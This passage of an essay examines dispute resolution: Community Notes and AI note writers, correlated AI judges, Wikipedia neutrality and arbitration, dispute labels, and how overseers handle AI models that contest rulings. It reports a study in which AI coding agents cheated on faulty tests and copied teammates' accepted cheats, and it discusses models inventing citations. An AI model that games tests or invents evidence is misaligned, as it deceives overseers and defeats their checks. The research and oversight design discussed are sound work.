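In a survey experiment, people who saw notes chosen this way were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post. In a test on the live site, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or share the posts. In an earlier survey, notes chosen this way reduced agreement with misleading posts by 41%, compared with 22% for notes chosen by a plain supermajority rule.

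The disadvantage is that most notes never appear. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 10.4% of human-written notes reach "helpful" status, even excluding undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. Another 9.0% end up "not helpful", and the remaining four-fifths stay undecided. With the excluded notes added back, the share that appears is probably closer to 5%.

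Some of those notes should stay hidden, but a true correction also stays hidden if one side refuses to accept it, and a false note can appear if both sides believe it. Agreement between opponents is good evidence that a note is fair, but weaker evidence that it is true.

People can also recruit raters. Columbia Journalism Review describes how the owner of a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note "not helpful". The note had reached "helpful" status within about three hours of being proposed and lost it about a day later. The timing suggests that the appeal worked but doesn't prove it. The journalists found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and one other.

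Sockpuppets could in principle also defeat the method. One operator could have some accounts rate like the left and others like the right for months, then use all of them to approve the same note. The equation would count this as agreement between opponents.

### What happened once AI could write notes

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI models write notes while only people rated them. X began doing this in September 2025.

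Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the center and on the right all rated the AI notes higher on average, even though X labels such notes as AI-written. Yet 13% of the AI notes appeared, compared with 18% of the human ones.

Timing probably explains much of the gap. X offered posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so human notes usually came first and collected more ratings (a median of 51, compared with 22 for AI notes). The scoring method's penalties have a larger effect on notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

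AI writers soon became much more important. In an early count, Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day. By June 2026, a single AI writer, built by the Community Notes team itself, wrote 52% of the notes that reached "helpful" status. The number of helpful notes per day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived, according to Miller and colleagues, who work on that team. For 42% of the posts with a helpful note, no human had proposed any note.

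Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, objects that a few bot operators now hold power meant for a community. Human raters still make the final decision, so the test of opposing views remains. But raters can only choose among the notes they are shown. If one writer overlooks a kind of misleading post, those posts go without notes across the whole site unless a person or another bot writes them.

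The AI writer also learns from ratings, and it deletes its own notes when early ratings suggest they will fail, sometimes after only three. This saves volunteers' time but probably discourages accurate notes that start out controversial. Raters may also become less independent. X users often ask its chatbot, Grok, whether a post is true, and the AI writer runs on versions of Grok. If raters on the left and right both consult Grok before rating a note, their agreement may mostly reflect the consistency of Grok's own outputs. It would be worth measuring how many raters do this.

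### When agents copy each other

Independent models can lose their independence by seeing one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so that correct code failed it. An agent could submit the correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected. The instructions forbade cheating.

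When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat did the same, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When 15 of 16 agents submitted similar code, it was closer to one agent's decision repeated 15 times, though an overseer might take it for strong confirmation.

Adding a line to the cheat's label to say that an audit had reversed its acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Acceptance seems to act as permission, and the code itself shows agents a method that works. Rejecting a cheat removes only the permission, so it would be safer to also keep rejected work out of the shared record, though Vaid did not test this.

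Warnings worked better before the record showed a cheat as accepted. After an honest agent warned them about the faulty test, 20% of agents copied a teammate's cheat when it had no label, compared with 82% when the record already showed it as accepted.

About 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, so these percentages may not apply to other models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied the cheat. The tasks were also unusual in that agents had no honest way to pass, which made a working cheat especially attractive.

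Agents may also copy each other to fit in. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) had groups of models play a game in which every player had to settle on the same color. Each player preferred one of two colors, but earned something if the group agreed on either and nothing if it didn't. ChatGPT 5.6-sol succeeded in 72% of its games, compared with 8% for six open models, partly because it followed its neighbors' majority more readily. Following the majority is sensible in a game that rewards agreement. It would make a model a poor juror, though the game didn't test whether the model would follow a majority that was wrong about a fact.

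Members of a group can share information and still decide separately. *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement* (Wu and Ito, 2025) simulated drones responding to disasters that shifted without warning. In some runs, the models controlling the drones discussed the situation and voted on one plan. In others, they discussed it and then each chose its own action. When conditions changed quickly, the drones that acted independently often covered more than 95% of the disasters, while the voting groups covered less than 65%.

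Sending drones to different places helps when there are several fires, but a factual question has only one right answer. For factual questions, the method is useful because each model makes its own decision after the discussion, so the overseer can still see which models disagree.

### Practical checks

Judges should come from different developers where possible, but the overseer shouldn't rely on company names to show that their errors are independent. The overseer should test this with questions that have trusted answers. Suppose two models are each right on 92% of 400 such questions. If their errors are independent, they should both be wrong on about three questions. With the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured, they would both be wrong on about 19. Someone should check the answer key for those 19 questions before attributing the shared errors to the models.

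The judges also need separate evidence, so each should run its own search. Two models from different companies that read the same mistaken web page count as one source.

The system should record each model's first answer before the model can see anyone else's answer or a reviewer's label. Only these first answers should count as separate votes. If a model later changes its answer, that may be the start of an agreement trap. For teams that have to share work, Vaid suggests marking code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

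Copies of the same model should count as one rater. Asking a model the same question five times can show how uncertain its answer is, because its answers may vary, but it won't reveal a mistake the model makes every time. Five agents that make the same unusual errors should also count as one rater, even if their operators give them different names.

This rule will sometimes merge judges who are independent. In the earlier example, treating five independent judges as one would lower accuracy from 84% to 70%. Treating five copies as independent would leave accuracy at 70% but make every verdict look 99% certain. The second mistake is usually worse, because an overseer who knows an answer is uncertain can still look for better evidence.

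## Wording the outcome when people still disagree

Independent judges with good evidence can still disagree, and readers need some answer in the meantime. Under Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, an article should describe such a dispute without taking part in it. Editors do this by choosing among a few kinds of sentence.

### Four ways to word a claim

Editors can state a claim as fact, attribute it to the people who hold it, describe it as disputed, or leave it out. Suppose the claim is that corrosion caused a road bridge to collapse:

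| Choice | Wording | Evidence that would justify it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State as fact | "Corrosion caused the collapse." | The official investigators and independent engineers agree, and no reliable source dissents |
| Attribute | "The safety board concluded that corrosion caused the collapse." | One reliable body has studied the cause, and nobody else has checked its work |
| Describe as disputed | "The safety board blamed corrosion, but engineers at two universities blamed a design error." | Reliable sources that did their own research reached different conclusions |
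| Leave out | No mention of corrosion | The only source is an anonymous blog post |

The right choice can change as evidence arrives. On the day after the collapse, editors should probably leave the claim out. Once the safety board reports, they can include the claim and attribute it to the board. If other engineers confirm the finding, they can drop the attribution.

Attribution isn't always safe, because it can present a fact as an opinion. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025), a guide written mostly by Wikimedia Foundation staff, gives the example "Scientists believe that the Earth is round", which is true but makes the Earth's shape sound like a matter of opinion.

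The guide also distinguishes bias from unreliability. The company that designed the bridge has an obvious interest in denying a design error, but editors can still cite its press release to report its position.

### Due weight and false balance

Due weight means giving each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. False balance makes views look more evenly supported than they are. If 18 of 20 engineering studies attribute a failure to corrosion and two attribute it to the design, an article that gives half its space to each theory will mislead readers even if every sentence is accurate.

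Editors can't simply count sources, because ten of the 18 studies might repeat the safety board's measurements. How much space a view deserves also depends on the article's subject. The belief that the Earth is flat deserves almost no space in an article about the Earth, but it has a long enough history for an article of its own.

Johnson and colleagues treat tone and due weight as separate parts of neutrality and consider due weight much harder to assess. Anyone can see that "the greatest singer of her generation" is an opinion, but a reader has to know what the singer's critics have published to judge whether an article gives them enough space.

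### How the reading of neutrality changed

Under an early version of Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, editors were supposed to present every view fairly, in a way its supporters would more or less accept, and "not make our articles assert any one of them as correct". Under that reading of neutrality, a homeopath could reasonably object to an article that called homeopathy ineffective, but today the English Wikipedia calls it a pseudoscience.

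The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson traced this change in *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss* (2024). He read successive versions of articles on contested subjects and classified how they treated fringe views, from presenting them as normal to actively debunking them. Over time, the articles moved toward debunking.

Steinsson argues that the neutrality policy was ambiguous enough to support either reading. Editors who opposed fringe claims won some early disputes, and those wins strengthened their reading of the policy in later ones. Editors who favored fringe content became discouraged and left, or were banned. The encyclopedia therefore changed partly because the group of people editing it had changed.

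Most readers will think this was an improvement, at least for medicine. But people can give up on a dispute even when they are right, so one side leaving doesn't show that its arguments were worse. It is also hard to tell from one encyclopedia's history how much of the change came from people leaving and how much from persuasion.

Similarly, if reviewers who dislike an AI company's rating guidelines quit, the remaining reviewers will agree with one another more often, and developers could easily conclude that the guidelines have become clearer. Developers should check who left before they treat higher agreement as progress.

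### The "Gaza genocide" article

In July 2024, after about two months of debate, editors renamed the article "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza" to "Gaza genocide". Supporters of the new title cited Holocaust historians, genocide scholars and legal experts to argue that there was a broad academic consensus, according to Ynetnews' *Amid Gaza war, Wikipedia editors conclude Israel guilty of genocide*.

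By November 2025, the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Gaza genocide defined it, without attribution, as the "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people" in Gaza by Israel. Gizmodo's *Wikipedia Article on Gaza Genocide Locked Over Alleged Bias* quotes the full opening paragraph, which went on to name bodies that had recognized the genocide, including a United Nations commission of inquiry and the International Association of Genocide Scholars.

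An administrator locked the page on October 28. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, joined the discussion on November 2 and wrote that the article "takes sides in an ongoing controversy". Some news outlets wrongly reported that Wales, who no longer has an administrator's powers, had locked the page himself. *Jimbo's book, an argument about genocide, and a train of shame* (Bri, Oltrepier and Smallbones, 2025) corrected the error.

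He suggested a first sentence reporting that various governments, legal bodies and NGOs "have described or rejected the characterization of Israel's actions in Gaza as genocide". Many editors objected, and one told him to "show your homework and argue your position" (Wilmot, 2026, *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts*). The Wikimedia Foundation said he was one of hundreds of thousands of editors and was expressing his own perspective.

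Wales's best argument is that, under Wikipedia's rules, editors should not state seriously contested assertions as facts. Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says ‘Gaza genocide’ page lacked neutrality* (2025) reports that he called the claim "highly contested". A defender of his position could add that the Genocide Convention requires intent to destroy a group in whole or in part, and that the International Court of Justice has not ruled on whether Israel had that intent. South Africa's case there will probably last until at least 2029. An article could report every expert finding of genocide without endorsing it.

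The editors' best argument is that due weight depends on reliable sources, and governments are often interested parties. One editor, quoted in NationofChange's *Wikipedia founders face backlash over push to rewrite ‘Gaza genocide’ entry* (2025), asked why the views of "largely impartial" UN and human rights scholars should count the same as those of "obviously partisan" commentators and governments. In a letter organized by advocacy groups, the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR, 2025) cited the genocide scholar Omer Bartov and Amnesty International, which had both concluded that Israel was committing genocide. On this view, Wales's sentence creates a false balance, because "described or rejected" doesn't tell readers who took which position or how many did.

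Another editor pointed out that Wikipedia doesn't describe the Earth's shape as "under debate" just because some people think it is flat. The comparison shows that neutrality doesn't require giving every view equal weight. It doesn't show that denying a genocide in Gaza is a fringe view, because some academics dispute that finding, while no geographer defends a flat Earth. Calling the claim "highly contested" doesn't settle the matter either, since governments also contest well-supported findings.

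The two sides partly disagree about which sources define the mainstream. The article's wording reflects a widely held view among genocide scholars and human rights organizations, but states are divided and the court has yet to decide. Some scholars also use definitions of genocide broader than the convention's, so the claim could be well established in one sense and unresolved in another. The neutrality policy requires editors to follow reliable sources in proportion, but people still have to decide which sources are relevant to the sentence.

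Editors could also have attributed the claim of genocide in the opening by naming the UN commission and the scholars' association, reporting Israel's denial and noting that the court had not ruled. This would avoid both endorsing the claim and implying an even split. Editors who consider the genocide an established fact would still object, because attribution can make a fact sound like an opinion, as in "Scientists believe that the Earth is round."

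In November 2026, the article still opened with essentially the same sentence. Later in the introduction, it reported that Israel and its supporters deny committing genocide and that some academics and countries dispute the finding. Wales had the harder task because existing text usually stays unless editors reach a consensus to change it.

An article's first sentence also matters outside Wikipedia, since AI chatbots draw heavily on the site. A chatbot that repeats the sentence passes on the editors' decision about which sources count, and its users won't see the talk page where the editors argued about it.

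### What researchers have measured

In *Is Wikipedia Biased?* (2012), Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu measured the political slant of about 28,000 Wikipedia articles on American politics by counting phrases that one party uses more than the other. Republicans in Congress, for example, were more likely to say "death tax" and Democrats "estate tax". The early articles leaned Democratic on average, and the lean shrank over Wikipedia's first decade.

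However, most articles changed little. The average moved toward the center mainly because people added new articles with the opposite slant, which did not help readers who read only one article.

Greenstein and Zhu then compared 3,918 pairs of articles on the same subjects in Wikipedia and *Encyclopædia Britannica*, in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (2018). Wikipedia's articles leaned further toward the Democrats and were more biased overall, meaning further from the center in either direction. The gap was smaller for articles with more revisions. Bias per word hardly differed, because Wikipedia's articles were longer and had room for more of the phrases used to measure bias.

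Counting partisan phrases mostly measures tone. An article could avoid them all and still omit the main criticism of a politician. The method also treats the midpoint between two parties as neutral, while Wikipedia's policy judges neutrality by the balance of reliable sources.

How often Wikipedia articles give each view its due weight is largely unknown, and nobody has a general way to measure it. A researcher would have to collect the reliable sources on a topic, classify their views and decide how prominent each view is. The editors in the Gaza dispute disagreed about the first step. Johnson and colleagues call neutrality on Wikipedia relatively understudied, and they warn against judging it from single edits, editors or sources, because biased contributions can combine into a fair article. Most of the research covers English Wikipedia, although 126 language editions have a neutrality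 policy.

### Storing both answers, or mapping what is on the ground

If two archives give different birth years for a composer, Wikidata's editors can store both and give each value one of three ranks:

- Preferred, for the best-supported or most current value.
- Normal, which is the default.
- Deprecated, for a value that editors know is wrong. Keeping it on the page, with a reason, discourages people from adding it again.

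Simple searches return the preferred values if there are any, and otherwise the normal ones. If both birth years have a normal rank, a program that expects one answer will receive two. If editors mark one as preferred, most programs will never show the other. The other year remains available to anyone who looks for it, but editors still have to decide what most people see. Ranking suits dates and quantities better than explanations of why a war began.

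OpenStreetMap's contributors usually draw one set of national borders. The OpenStreetMap Foundation's policy on disputed territories favors the set that is most widely recognized and best fits the situation on the ground, which generally means physical control. A mapper can find out which country's guards staff a checkpoint without deciding who should own the land.

If a map draws borders according to who controls the ground, an army can change them by seizing territory. In November 2018, the volunteers who handle data disputes at OpenStreetMap decided that the map should show Crimea as part of Russia, which had controlled it since 2014. A month later, the OpenStreetMap Foundation's board reversed the decision and restored an arrangement that placed Crimea within both Russia's and Ukraine's borders. The rule relied on observable facts, but it still needed an exception when the result looked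 like approval of the seizure.

The rule is still useful for AI disputes. A log could record as fact that the coding agent opened an anonymized copy of the customer records. The claim that this broke a rule should appear only with the name of whoever made it.

### Language models as neutral editors

Researchers can test models on past corrections by Wikipedia's editors. The Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus contains pairs of sentences from before and after an editor removed bias. In *WETBench*, Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2025) extended the corpus to Portuguese and Vietnamese but found far fewer such corrections in those languages.

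*Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze et al., 2024) tested whether several models could identify biased edits when given Wikipedia's neutrality rules. The models were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some flagged too many edits and others too few, so a company's choice of model also determines how strict the checking will be.

The models were better at rewriting. They removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but they also made many changes the editors had not. Members of the public preferred the AI versions and rated them more neutral than the editors' versions 70% of the time. This could mean the models were more thorough, or that people who don't know Wikipedia's rules mistake blandness for neutrality. Either way, an editor would have to check all the extra changes.

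Today's models are much stronger and would probably score higher. But a perfect score would show only that a model can correct a sentence's wording. Judging due weight requires comparing the sentence with what the reliable sources say.

AI companies have adopted rules similar to Wikipedia's. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, the public document describing how its models should behave, OpenAI told them to describe significant views fairly and avoid giving undue weight to fringe opinions. Like Wikipedia's policy, the document leaves open how to decide what counts as fringe when experts and governments disagree.

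In October 2025, OpenAI published a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from different political positions. Among other things, it checked whether the model expressed political opinions of its own or covered only one side. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in ordinary use showed signs of political bias. Most conversations aren't about politics, so this figure is weak evidence of how often bias appears in political ones.

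Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair asked for the same kind of help from opposite sides, such as an argument for one party's health policy and an argument for the other's. A model graded whether the two replies were equally thorough and willing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94% of pairs, GPT-5 in 89% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did the main grading, a concern because models tend to favor answers from similar models. Anthropic repeated the grading with other models, including GPT-5, and got similar results.

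Tests like this are useful for political opinions, where a model should help both sides equally, but they would give the wrong result on a question that evidence has settled. A model that argued equally well that vaccines cause autism and that they don't would look even-handed. To detect false balance, a company could choose questions on which surveys have measured expert opinion, then ask readers of the model's answers to estimate what share of experts hold each view. If 95% of experts agree and readers estimate 60%, the answers give the minority too much weight.

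### A record for unresolved disputes

When models, or a model and its overseer, can't settle a claim, they need to leave something that other people and agents can use. A short record would do this better than a single answer. Suppose a company's forecasting model and its sales director disagree about why sales fell:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | The price increase in March caused the fall in sales |
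| Positions | The forecasting model says it did. The sales director blames a competitor's new product |
| Evidence | Sales fell 12% after both events, which happened in the same week. No data separates their effects |
| Status | Disputed |
| Date | Recorded on April 3. Review on June 30, after a price trial in two regions |

A claim's status should determine how any agent words it. An agent can state an "established" claim as fact but must name the source of an "attributed" one. For a "disputed" claim, the agent must present both positions in proportion to their evidence. It should leave out an "unsupported" claim unless someone asks about it. If the cause of the lost sales is disputed, an agent writing next year's budget would mention both explanations instead of assuming one.

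The evidence field should include what both sides accept, such as the 12% fall, so that nobody treats the whole subject as uncertain. As in Wikidata, a new entry should never overwrite an old position. The sales director is a party to the dispute, so someone else should set the status. No one appears to have tested this kind of record on AI disputes.

### Labels that reward manufactured doubt

A standing "disputed" label could help people who profit from doubt. In 1969, an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product". The industry didn't have to prove that cigarettes were safe if it could persuade smokers that the question was still open. AI makes it even easier to create the appearance of a dispute, because one operator can have hundreds of agents object to an entry within minutes.

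Wikipedia has a small version of this problem with the tags that warn readers about an article's neutrality. According to Wikipedia's NPOV dispute page, editors who do nothing on an article except repeatedly add or remove the tag are probably abusing it.

A claim should therefore get the label only if an objection to it identifies a specific error or cites a reliable source with its own evidence. The label should also apply to the narrowest possible claim. Scientists might agree that a chemical raises the risk of cancer but disagree about how much, and a label on the whole entry would hide their agreement.

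Labels should also expire. Suppose people successfully challenge 2% of the unlabeled entries in a database each month. If no label ever comes off, about 52% of the entries will have one after three years (1 − 0.98³⁶), and readers will learn to ignore them. If labels expire after three months unless someone presents new evidence, only about 6% of entries will have one at any time.

The label may expire too early. A researcher with a sound objection may need two years to finish a study, and a company that wants the objection to disappear only has to wait. The record should therefore keep the objection after the label expires, and the label should return as soon as new evidence appears. Some questions, such as whether mandatory voting is authoritarian, may never produce decisive evidence. For those, showing at each review that informed people still disagree should be enough to keep the label.

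## Hearing appeals and repairing unclear rules

A "disputed" label helps people judge how far to trust a claim, but it doesn't address misconduct, such as inventing the evidence or ignoring an instruction to stop. On Wikipedia, the worst of these cases go to the Arbitration Committee, which can ban an editor from the whole site.

### The Arbitration Committee

Jimmy Wales announced the Committee in December 2003 to take over powers he had held, including the power to ban editors. It began with 12 members and now has 15. Editors elect some members every December, for terms of one to three years, according to Grisel's *Canceling Disputes* (2023).

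Any editor can request a case, but the arbitrators first check whether the parties have tried ordinary ways of settling the dispute. Other editors can post statements about the request. If the arbitrators accept it, the parties submit evidence by a deadline and within a word limit, and anyone can suggest findings on a "workshop" page. A few arbitrators then draft a decision. Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee party guide lists its parts as principles, findings of fact, remedies and enforcement, and the arbitrators vote on these separately. They can therefore agree that an editor misrepresented a source and still reject a proposed ban. Remedies range from a warning to a ban from one subject (a "topic ban") or from the site.

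The Committee also hears appeals against its own remedies. According to Wikipedia's list of Committee motions, in April 2024 the Committee lifted an editor's ban from articles on Armenia and Azerbaijan. It set an 18-month probation, during which any uninvolved administrator could restore the ban.

Wales originally kept the right to overrule the Committee. In 2012 the Committee heard an appeal from TimidGuy, an editor Wales had banned. The Signpost's *Arbitration report* (2012) records the Committee's ruling that nobody could appeal such a case back to Wales. Editors removed Wales's remaining power over the Committee's decisions by referendum in May 2023, according to Wikipedia's history of the Committee.

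### Why it judges conduct

Under Wikipedia's arbitration policy, the Committee may interpret existing rules but may not create new policy "by fiat" or rule on content. The Committee's fifteen volunteers can't know every subject in the encyclopedia, and a binding ruling on an article's text would soon be out of date. If arbitrators had power over content, their elections would also become contests over what articles should say.

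The drawback is that an editor can misuse sources politely for years. Every edit has a citation, and the person who finally loses patience and swears looks like the guilty one. Grisel argues that experienced editors turn disputes about content into disputes about conduct, where their knowledge of the rules gives them an advantage.

The Committee partly closed this gap in 2023. The historians Jan Grabowski and Shira Klein had published an essay on Wikipedia's coverage of Jewish history in Poland, and Klein said a group of committed editors had skewed that coverage. The Committee confirmed that manipulating sources is misconduct, tightened the limits on sources in that area and gave three editors topic bans. An arbitrator can compare a sentence with the page it cites without settling the historical dispute. Such checks take much longer than spotting an insult, and they won't catch an editor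 who quotes accurately but only from sources that favor one side.

### Special rules for contentious topics

Some subjects produce so many disputes that the Committee sets stricter rules for everyone who edits them. People need at least 500 edits and an account at least 30 days old to edit articles about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. They may revert only once a day, instead of the three times usually allowed.

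In these areas, Wikipedia's *Contentious topics/Administrator instructions* also lets a single administrator impose restrictions from a standard list. Any other restriction needs rough agreement among administrators after at least 24 hours of discussion.

In January 2025 the Committee gave topic bans to six editors it regarded as pro-Palestine and two it regarded as pro-Israel, because of their behavior. It also introduced a "balanced editing restriction", which caps an editor's edits on the conflict at about a third of their total.

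In areas where mistakes do serious harm, an organization could set similar rules for AI agents, such as limiting each operator to one change per day and requiring human approval for each change. Nobody would first have to prove that a particular agent was at fault. But reliable agents would face the same delays as unreliable ones.

### Does an editor's standing affect the outcome?

*Conflict and Control* covers 1,483 cases that editors proposed between 2004 and 2023. Participants were far more experienced than the average editor. The Committee was also more likely to accept cases from filers with higher standing in the community, measured by role, time on the site and number of edits. This doesn't prove favoritism, because experienced editors may write better requests. But the Committee may still decline to hear a newcomer who has a good case and writes a clumsy request.

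Grisel studied what happens to the losing side, using all 524 cases decided between February 2004 and July 2020 and interviews with 28 people, including arbitrators and editors they had sanctioned. Grisel estimated how well connected editors were by counting their edits to pages about Wikipedia's rules and governance. Among sanctioned editors, those with fewer such edits tended to receive harsher sanctions, which ranged from a formal reprimand to a site ban.

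Warnings, the mildest sanction, are an exception to the pattern because they went mostly to editors with few of these edits. Grisel suggests that experienced editors rarely need a warning. The figures also don't show whether well-connected editors were favored or behaved better, because they don't compare them with poorly connected editors who did the same thing.

The interviews support the charge of favoritism more directly. A former arbitrator said it was "very hard" for the Committee to resist "if enough people push it". In a case about drug prices, at least 30 editors posted opening statements. One arbitrator admitted that longtime contributors get more leeway. Unlike editors who lost, arbitrators have no obvious reason to blame politics.

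Other research is more favorable to the Committee. A 2017 study found that its decisions depended little on editors' nationality, activity or experience, though a shortage of time affected them much more than it affects ordinary courts. An earlier statistical study by the law professors David Hoffman and Salil Mehra found that the Committee mostly did ignore content, and that its remedies were related to the type of misconduct. Grisel quotes their conclusion that dispute resolution serves to "weed out problematic users while weeding potentially productive users back in".

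If that is the aim, leniency toward a productive editor is partly deliberate. It may help the encyclopedia, but it is unfair to a newcomer who gets a harsher penalty for the same offense. An AI company could be tempted to excuse its most profitable model in the same way. Reviewers could guard against this by setting the usual penalty for each offense in advance and removing the names of the model and its operator from the log before judging it. They should also ignore how many agents file statements in support.

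### Taking away a model's standing

The split between conduct and content is useful for AI because evidence is often easier to check than a conclusion. Suppose a model warns that two drugs are dangerous together and cites three papers, two of which don't exist. The overseer can immediately withdraw the model's permission to file medical reports and label the warning "unsupported" rather than "false". A pharmacist or another model can still investigate the warning.

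One invented reference may just reflect the model's ordinary error rate. If a model normally invents 1% of its references, a sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of containing at least one. The chance of four or more is about 1 in 600, so finding that many would justify a suspension while someone looks for the cause. Like a topic ban, the suspension should cover only the work affected, and it could end with a month of checking every citation.

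### When a model disputes a ruling

The overseer may be wrong. Suppose the overseer rules that the coding agent broke the rule on customer records, but the agent maintains that the rule allows anonymized copies. The agent should stop opening the copies, because the ruling stands during the appeal, and explain its objection once, on the record. Someone who didn't make the ruling should then review the objection, for the same reason that Wales couldn't hear a further appeal from TimidGuy.

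Courts already work somewhat like this. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that a system of precedent sometimes requires judges to follow decisions they disagree with. *Judge AI* (2026) considers a future in which AI settles low-stakes disputes that only require applying rules mechanically, subject to review by human judges. If there were too many appeals from models for people to read, a model from another developer could similarly decide the routine ones. People would review a sample of its decisions and hear all the serious cases.

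Giving the overseer the last word can be safer even when the overseer is usually wrong. In a hypothetical set of 100 disputes, the model is right in 80 and the overseer in 20. Each wrong ruling that stands does one unit of harm because useful work goes undone. Each time the model overrides a correct ruling, it does ten units of harm because it may irreversibly delete or leak something. The total harm is 80 units if the rulings stand and 200 (20 × 10) if the model can override them. A review that reverses half of the wrong rulings before they do harm would reduce the 80 to 40.

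These numbers are only an illustration. If an override meant a loss of three units instead of ten, letting the model decide would lead to a smaller loss. But an overseer rarely knows the true numbers, and a mistaken or deceptive model's arguments may sound just as confident as a correct model's.

The overseer's mistakes can still do serious harm. A hospital's model might correctly report a dangerous dose and then obey an instruction to drop the matter. One safeguard would be to let a single overseer stop an action but require a second person's approval to proceed over a model's safety objection. The company should also keep a contested ruling out of training until the review is finished, because training could otherwise remove the model's objection before anyone has answered it. The model has to follow the ruling, but it shouldn't have to say it agrees.

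A group can make the final decision instead of one person. In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Schneider proposes that online communities let an AI agent run their sites under a written constitution, and suggests a supermajority vote as one possible check on the agent. A vote protects members from one bad overseer, but it would be too slow to stop the agent in an emergency.

### Disputes that point to a bad rule

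If people keep making the same appeal, the rule may be the problem. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how the American legal system keeps interpretations of unclear rules consistent by ranking some laws above others, following earlier rulings and using shared principles of interpretation. AI developers can also look for unclear rules before anyone complains.

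In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used disagreement between models to find faults in OpenAI's Model Spec. They generated more than 300,000 requests that set two reasonable values against each other. In one, a user asks for a paragraph guaranteeing the board that a move to the cloud will cut costs by 50%, with no caveats. Twelve models from four companies answered, and another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favors it).

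They measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores on whichever of the two values divided the models more. If half the models score 1 and half score 4, the standard deviation is 1.5, their threshold for high disagreement.

Three models then checked answers from five OpenAI models against the spec. All five answers failed for 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and 5.1% of those on which OpenAI's models disagreed strongly. When all five fail, the rules may be impossible to follow. Some of these requests exposed a conflict between assuming the user has good intentions and withholding information that could be dangerous.

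Disagreement is therefore a reason to read the rule again, but it usually doesn't reveal a contradiction. The three checkers also agreed only moderately with one another (a kappa of 0.42), often because they interpreted the same rule differently. One saw nothing wrong with a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution at a parent's request, while another thought it broke the rules on accuracy.

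Models may also disagree because of their training, or they may all handle a contradiction the same way, which hides it. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, instead had a language model examine the text of the spec. Their system split the spec into 405 rules and grouped related rules of equal authority. It reported a conflict only if it could describe a situation in which no answer would satisfy both rules. People confirmed five of its 13 reports. In one of the five, a user asks a model to add comments to code that contains a syntax error and to return only the code. Under one rule, the model should leave everything else unchanged, but under another, the code should run. OpenAI has begun discussing the five conflicts internally.

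Rules can affect one another even when they don't contradict each other. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether conversations broke any of 57 rules adapted from the same spec. In one conversation, an AI told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when it saw all 57 rules. The models' verdicts on rules presented together conflicted with their verdicts on the same rules presented separately in roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules and 40–80% with all 57.

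Some of that increase comes simply from running more checks. If a model wrongly reports a violation in 1% of separate checks, 57 checks will produce at least one false report 44% of the time. But most individual rules also had significantly different violation rates in the two settings, and almost all were applied more leniently in the full set. Neither setting is necessarily correct, because one rule can reasonably limit another. Rewriting the rules to state such relationships explicitly made the verdicts more consistent.

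A model may also hide an ambiguity by using one meaning of a word without mentioning the others. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses an American judge who asked a language model for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", a word with several plausible meanings. The answer looked like a fact about English, but the parties were disputing which of those meanings applied. An overseer should therefore ask a model to list the possible readings of a rule before it applies one.

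### When nobody has written the rule

In 2019, editors of the Dutch Wikipedia wanted a model to rate article quality. They had labels for the worst and best articles but had been discussing the levels in between since 2004 without agreeing on them. They didn't want to adopt the English scale, so the model had no written standard to follow.

*Collective Meaning Cascades but Strange Ducks Swim Upstream* (Halfaker, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the editors and developers wrote the standard and built the model together. They began with a deliberately crude five-level scale, on which articles of 3,000 to 5,000 bytes counted as middling. Editors then reviewed the model's ratings of 100 articles, and their objections showed what they cared about, such as the quality of sources.

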